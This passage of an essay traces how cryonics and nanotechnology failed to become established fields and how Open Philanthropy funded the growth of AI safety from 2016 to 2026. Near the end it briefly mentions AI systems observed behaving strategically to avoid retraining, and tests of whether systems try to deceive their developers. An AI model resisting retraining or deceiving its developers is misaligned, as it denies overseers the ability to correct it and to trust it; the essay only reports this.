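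Muehlhauser also offered the simpler explanation that both fields may have stalled entirely because their central claims were questionable. There is a good case for this. In 2016, *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology blog, cited the recovery of rabbit kidneys from −45°C as a hopeful result. Cryonicists store people at temperatures about 150 degrees colder.

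The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the 2006 review's finding that experiments to support predictions about molecular manufacturing systems did not appear to exist. The reviewers had not ruled the idea out, since they wanted someone to do the experiments. Still, the lack of experiments could reasonably have led a young chemist to choose another subject, even one who had not heard of any feud.

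Doubt does not always stop a field. Darwin pointed out that governments had spent $20 billion over 40 years on fusion power without learning whether it would ever be practical. But fusion had advantages over cryonics. Physicists knew that it powered the sun, and governments at first thought it might matter as much for security as nuclear fission had.

Doubt and hostility are also hard to separate because each reinforces the other. Charles Grodzicki, a supporter of cryonics, told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that most people stay away because they don't think it is valid science. Many of them may have learned that view from cryobiologists. Hostility can also prevent research that might settle the matter. Darwin reports that in 1981 a supervisor threatened to fire a well-known organ researcher unless he gave up his links to cryonics.

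Comparing fields with equally doubtful claims, some on good terms with neighbouring scientists and some not, could help tell the explanations apart. Darwin suggested spinal cord research as a candidate. In the early 1970s, medical opinion was that damaged spinal cords could never regrow. Paralysed patients set up groups to pay for research on a cure anyway, and the few scientists working on the problem gladly took their money. The comparison is imperfect because the patients were only paying for research, while cryonicists were already freezing people.

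It would also help to know why particular projects failed. If Darwin described the dog research correctly, the Society rejected sound work because of who had done it, which is direct evidence that exclusion did harm. But in 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman offered to test how well the existing freezing methods worked, and cryonicists turned him down because they could not afford it. A philanthropist could have paid for the test, and might also have gained the field an ally. These two cases can't show whether exclusion or lack of money was the more common problem.

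### Ned Seeman's twenty years

DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA to build tiny structures, is a useful comparison with Drexler's field. It appears in a later study of how technology-focused academic fields become self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* contains short histories that they call speculative attempts by non-experts. They list atomically precise manufacturing, a near-synonym for molecular nanotechnology, as never established.

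They date the establishment of DNA nanotechnology to 2001. By then, Ned Seeman had worked on it for about 20 years, gradually finding techniques and building impressive structures that had no practical use. In the early 2000s the tools became good enough for researchers to make DNA walkers, which are molecules that move along a track, and DNA origami, in which long strands fold into chosen shapes. Many new research groups then joined the field.

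Seeman did the technical work first and his field grew, as one would expect from Muehlhauser's account. But Seeman also had a method that worked, and other laboratories could build on each result, which is a simpler explanation that fits his success just as well. His field was also not entirely separate from Drexler's. Snodin chose 2001 partly because the National Nanotechnology Initiative was starting then, and Drexler's publicity had helped bring about the initiative.

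Two other histories in the study suggest that a field's results matter more than how its advocates behave. Work on RNA vaccines stalled in the mid-1990s because the injections had deadly side effects in animals, and the field came to look like a dead end. Two scientists spent about a decade on the problem, and commercial interest began after they solved it in 2005. Lab-grown meat became established in 2013, when a prototype burger was unveiled at a publicity event. The publicity seems not to have harmed the field, perhaps because it had a prototype to show.

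### After 2017

Relations between cryobiologists and cryonicists have improved. Cryonics (2016), a magazine of the movement, reported that few scientists still openly said cryonics *shouldn't* work, but that scientists' doubts about whether it would work had changed little in 50 years. The Society for Cryobiology removed the exclusion from its bylaws in December 2017. Its 2018 statement, which Darwin's article now includes as an update, calls cryonics "an act of speculation or hope, not science" and treats it as outside the Society's concern.

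Chemists have built working molecular machines and won the 2016 Nobel Prize for them. But as of 2026, nobody is known to have built anything like Drexler's assembler or to have revived a frozen person.

Cryonics has not become ordinary medicine even though the Society is now friendlier to it, which slightly favours the view that doubtful claims were the main obstacle. The evidence is weak, because scientists who chose other careers in the 1980s would not have come back when a bylaw changed.

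## How Open Philanthropy built up AI safety, 2016 to 2026

Almost a year before Muehlhauser published his account of cryonics, Open Philanthropy was worried that AI researchers might turn against people who studied the risks of AI. In May 2016, Karnofsky warned in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that publicity about the risks could lead to inaccurate news stories and then to premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed the regulation might become hostile to the whole subject. He also thought promoting particular lines of research without the support of leading AI researchers could make people take the work less seriously.

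### The plan came first

Karnofsky announced that AI safety, the technical and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, would get more of Open Philanthropy's senior staff time that year than any other cause. His reason was that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

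He expected to fund academic centres, workshops, individual researchers and open calls for particular kinds of project. He also wanted fellowships for people who would understand both AI and its risks. Few projects were ready for funding. The few organisations working on the risks overlapped little with mainstream AI research. He hoped that top AI researchers would come to play leading roles.

To learn how those researchers might react, the staff asked to talk with 35 people they did not know well, and deliberately approached sceptics. They had spoken to 25 by the time of the post and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. This was only mildly encouraging, because a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

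Open Philanthropy therefore already had its methods and its fear of a quarrel with AI researchers before Muehlhauser's report came out. The case studies could have made the staff more confident in these choices, but did not prompt them unless early findings reached Karnofsky while he was writing. That is possible, since his list of current work included a search for "past cases in which philanthropists helped support the growth of technical fields". His colleagues' fear of a quarrel could also have drawn Muehlhauser to two fields that had been through one.

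### Professors, students and workshops

A year later Daniel Dewey, the programme officer in charge of AI risk, described the strategy as field-building. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) asked his audience to imagine two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives early and somewhat by surprise, when hardly anyone has spent a career thinking about it. In the other, professionals have worked on the problems for years and criticised one another's ideas. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second world, so Open Philanthropy would try to bring that world about.

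He also had a practical reason, which was that a funder can measure whether a field is growing but can't rerun the future to see which grants helped. This reasoning is sensible but limited, because a field can grow quickly while working on the wrong problems.

The technical side concerned misalignment, the danger that AI systems will not reliably do what their operators want. It looked fairly easy to build because people in machine learning already had the right skills, but they lacked a way to start. Students need professors who can supervise them, professors need students who care about the subject, and both need workshops where they can meet others working on it. Dewey called these "chickens and eggs" and thought a philanthropist could help by paying for all of them.

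Open Philanthropy's largest academic grants had gone to Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and to Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. Smaller planning grants gave the staff time to talk with other professors about where their interests overlapped. Open Philanthropy also held a workshop for current and possible grantees, and Dewey was pleased with how quickly they took up the problems. He hoped to offer a fellowship for PhD students that autumn. Open Philanthropy named its first AI fellows in 2018.

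This was active funding in Karnofsky's sense. The staff worked closely with professors because Open Philanthropy's research interests were unusual and hard to explain. Dewey argued that paying PhD students to start on the problems right away was among the fastest ways to get experts, because they already had many of the necessary skills. This was his answer to the concern that PhD students were too slow an investment if transformative AI might come within 20 years.

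The other half of the job was AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do as AI becomes more powerful. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". The work needed people who understood geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and he knew of no academic discipline that already had them. Open Philanthropy was supporting the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, talking to think tanks and government groups, and making a few experimental grants to see who would do good work.

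Muehlhauser's report could have been most useful here, because bioethics also lacked a natural home until its founders set up new centres. The report was already out, but Dewey mentioned neither it nor bioethics, and he asked his listeners for ideas. This is weak evidence that he had not found a model in the case studies. A short talk is a poor place to look for citations, but this was an obvious moment to mention such a model.

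### Funding policy work without knowing which policies help

If the case studies affected grants, they most likely did so through Muehlhauser, who went on to run Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, the policy part of AI safety. In 2020 he explained his priorities in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which began with a piece of history that was not from his earlier report.

When the Soviet Union was breaking up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on who would control the weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators' law, which Carter helped to draft, paid for former Soviet states to dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more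 than 7,600 warheads.

The foundations' share of the credit is uncertain. A note to the post quotes Carter's later account that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. Muehlhauser said he was using the case only to show that governing a technology can have very large effects. The case is little help in understanding how to create a field, because the foundations were paying established experts to write about an emergency.

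Muehlhauser argued for field-building because he could not tell whether many policies would be good or bad if they succeeded, a problem he called sign uncertainty. For example, strict AI regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of the 60% is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 40 − 30 = 10 units, at $100,000 each, and a grant that looked excellent may no longer be worth making.

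Open Philanthropy therefore paid for research into which policies would help, for advice to governments and companies, and for scholarships, career advice and new institutions. It supported advocacy only for the few goals its staff had come to think were good. Its grantees included GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

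Training people is attractive under this kind of uncertainty because they can change their minds as they learn more. But some of them may still end up promoting harmful policies. Karnofsky had raised a similar worry about political groups in 2013. The main text of the 2020 post does not mention the case studies, and its argument does not depend on what Muehlhauser learned about bioethics.

### A larger field and a broader strategy

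Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called Karnofsky's 2016 view of AI, and the field-building investments that went with it, "very prescient" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025). He also said that the organisation had spent much of its first decade learning, including about the history of philanthropy. This acknowledges the history project in general terms, but he named no case study as the source of any AI grant.

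By then the staff had many more things to pay for. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, divided the work of 2025 into three parts:

- Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and where they are heading, for example by testing whether they can help with cyberattacks or try to deceive their developers.
- Safeguards are technical and political protections, from methods of controlling AI systems to safety standards and laws. Open Philanthropy had recently issued a $40 million request for proposals for technical research.
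- Capacity is the supply of capable people and organisations, which Open Philanthropy supports through fellowships, courses, conferences and career advice.

Field-building had been nearly the whole strategy in Dewey's talk. Now most field-building came under capacity, while other money went to specific products. Berger reported that the technical team spent about $25 million in 2024 on better tests of AI agents, and that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them.

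Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, wrote in 2026 that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff made up a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. Bergal argued that people in the field still underrate this work. She reasoned that if you persuade one equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety, you roughly double what you could have done alone.

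The evidence for this came mostly from surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the second survey, 329 people listed the four most important influences on their careers, without a set of options to choose from. A programme or organisation that the team was funding appeared on 60% of the lists. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by the career advisers 80,000 Hours at 20%, effective altruism conferences at 12%, and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, at 11%.

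The survey appears to support Muehlhauser's finding that obvious methods like these often work. But it has the same weakness as his evidence, because it left out students who went to the same groups and then chose other careers. People are also unreliable judges of what they would have done otherwise, and an influence can be important without being decisive.

By 2025, the field had grown to the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. These figures come from a rough tally based on organisations' websites, LinkedIn pages and published research. A similar tally in 2022 gave 300 and 100. Estimates for the early years are much less reliable, but someone who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on catastrophic risks from AI. The field is still small. Berger and Oehlsen compared it with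 climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers.

It is hard to say how much of this growth Open Philanthropy caused, for the same reason as with bioethics. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and made millions of people think about AI, and some of them would have gone into AI safety without any grants. But those newcomers needed somewhere to train, and Open Philanthropy funds MATS, a research training programme that was taking more than 100 people a year by early 2025.

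### Would a mass campaign repeat the cryonicists' mistake?

Ben West, a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, did apply Muehlhauser's findings to AI safety. In *Ben_West's Quick takes* (West 2021), a running thread of short comments, he suggested in May 2023 that the report might hold lessons for attempts to build a mass movement around AI safety. In the comment, which received no replies, he quoted the report's account of how cryonicists and nanotechnologists had courted the public, dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields and then been shut out.

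AI safety depends on AI researchers for recruits, technical advice and access to the most advanced systems, so a campaign that treats them all as villains could drive away people who might otherwise have helped. Bergal lists this among the harms capacity-building can do, since it can misrepresent important ideas to a broad audience and alienate people who would have been sympathetic.

But AI safety in 2023 was in a much stronger position than cryonics had ever been. On 30 May, less than three weeks after West's comment, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Berger and Oehlsen add that Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another of the best-known AI researchers, had turned their work towards safety. The equivalent for cryonics would have been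 the president of the Society for Cryobiology taking it up. By 2025 researchers had also begun to observe some of the predicted problems, such as AI systems that behave strategically to avoid retraining, whereas cryonicists had no comparable evidence.

Mass campaigners on AI also have a different aim from the cryonicists, who needed scientists to do the research. The campaigners mostly want laws, and legislators respond to voters. Supporters of more campaigning say that American AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate, and that sensible proposals are making no progress because so few people are pressing for them.

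Rudeness could still harm a campaign, because researchers who agree that AI is dangerous may disagree completely about stopping its development, and many of them work for the companies the campaign would attack. AI safety already has eminent supporters, so the cryonics case is a poor guide to whether publicity will make the field look disreputable, but it is more useful for judging the harm that contempt for those supporters might do.

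### Insular funders and too many researchers

Karnofsky worried in 2016 that Open Philanthropy might be in an "echo chamber", with its closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views. Critics now say this happened. In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group looked up the AI safety staff of five large funders, including Open Philanthropy, and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. The group's head was not a neutral observer, since all five funders had declined to fund the group and it had closed.

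The same critic complained that the funders decided by intuition. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about the group's political skill and lobbying record but gave no scores or benchmarks. The critic wanted AI funders to award points against written criteria, as public programmes for homeless people often do, but would let them overrule the total if they explained why.

Open Philanthropy publishes criteria for its governance grants, such as an applicant's track record and the cost-effectiveness of the budget, but it weighs them together without a formula. Its staff say they turn down most proposals, often because another funder would be a better fit or the team has other priorities. A manager at another funder said that reliable cost-effectiveness figures are very hard to produce for this kind of work, so grantmakers have to rely on their best judgement.

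Berger and Oehlsen defend the range of views Open Philanthropy supports. It funded researchers who found that AI language models could help untrained people make new pathogens, and others who found that current models added little to the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking on AI. This is a fair answer to the charge that it funds only people who agree with it, but not to the complaint about experience, because people with similar careers can fund a wide range of opinions and still share the same blind spots.

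The case studies partly support both sides. The conservative funders Teles studied relied on their own judgement of people, much as Open Philanthropy does. But Open Philanthropy spent years studying how older foundations worked, so it is odd that its AI teams seem to have hired so few people who had made grants at one.

Another complaint is about training. guneyulasturker, a forum user who was planning an organisation to build the field of AI welfare, wrote that many people think the AI safety talent pipeline has become "over-optimized for researchers". The complaint has some merit. By one estimate, technical research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field a year earlier. Meanwhile, organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise the newcomers, and people who can run operations or start new programmes.

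Bergal largely agrees about the shortage but attributes it to what people want to do. Funders are more enthusiastic about capacity-building than the people who might do it, and many new hires at research and policy organisations could do more good by founding or helping to lead a training programme. Fellowships probably contribute to the shortage too, since most of them select for research skill and teach research, which makes their graduates more likely to want to be researchers.
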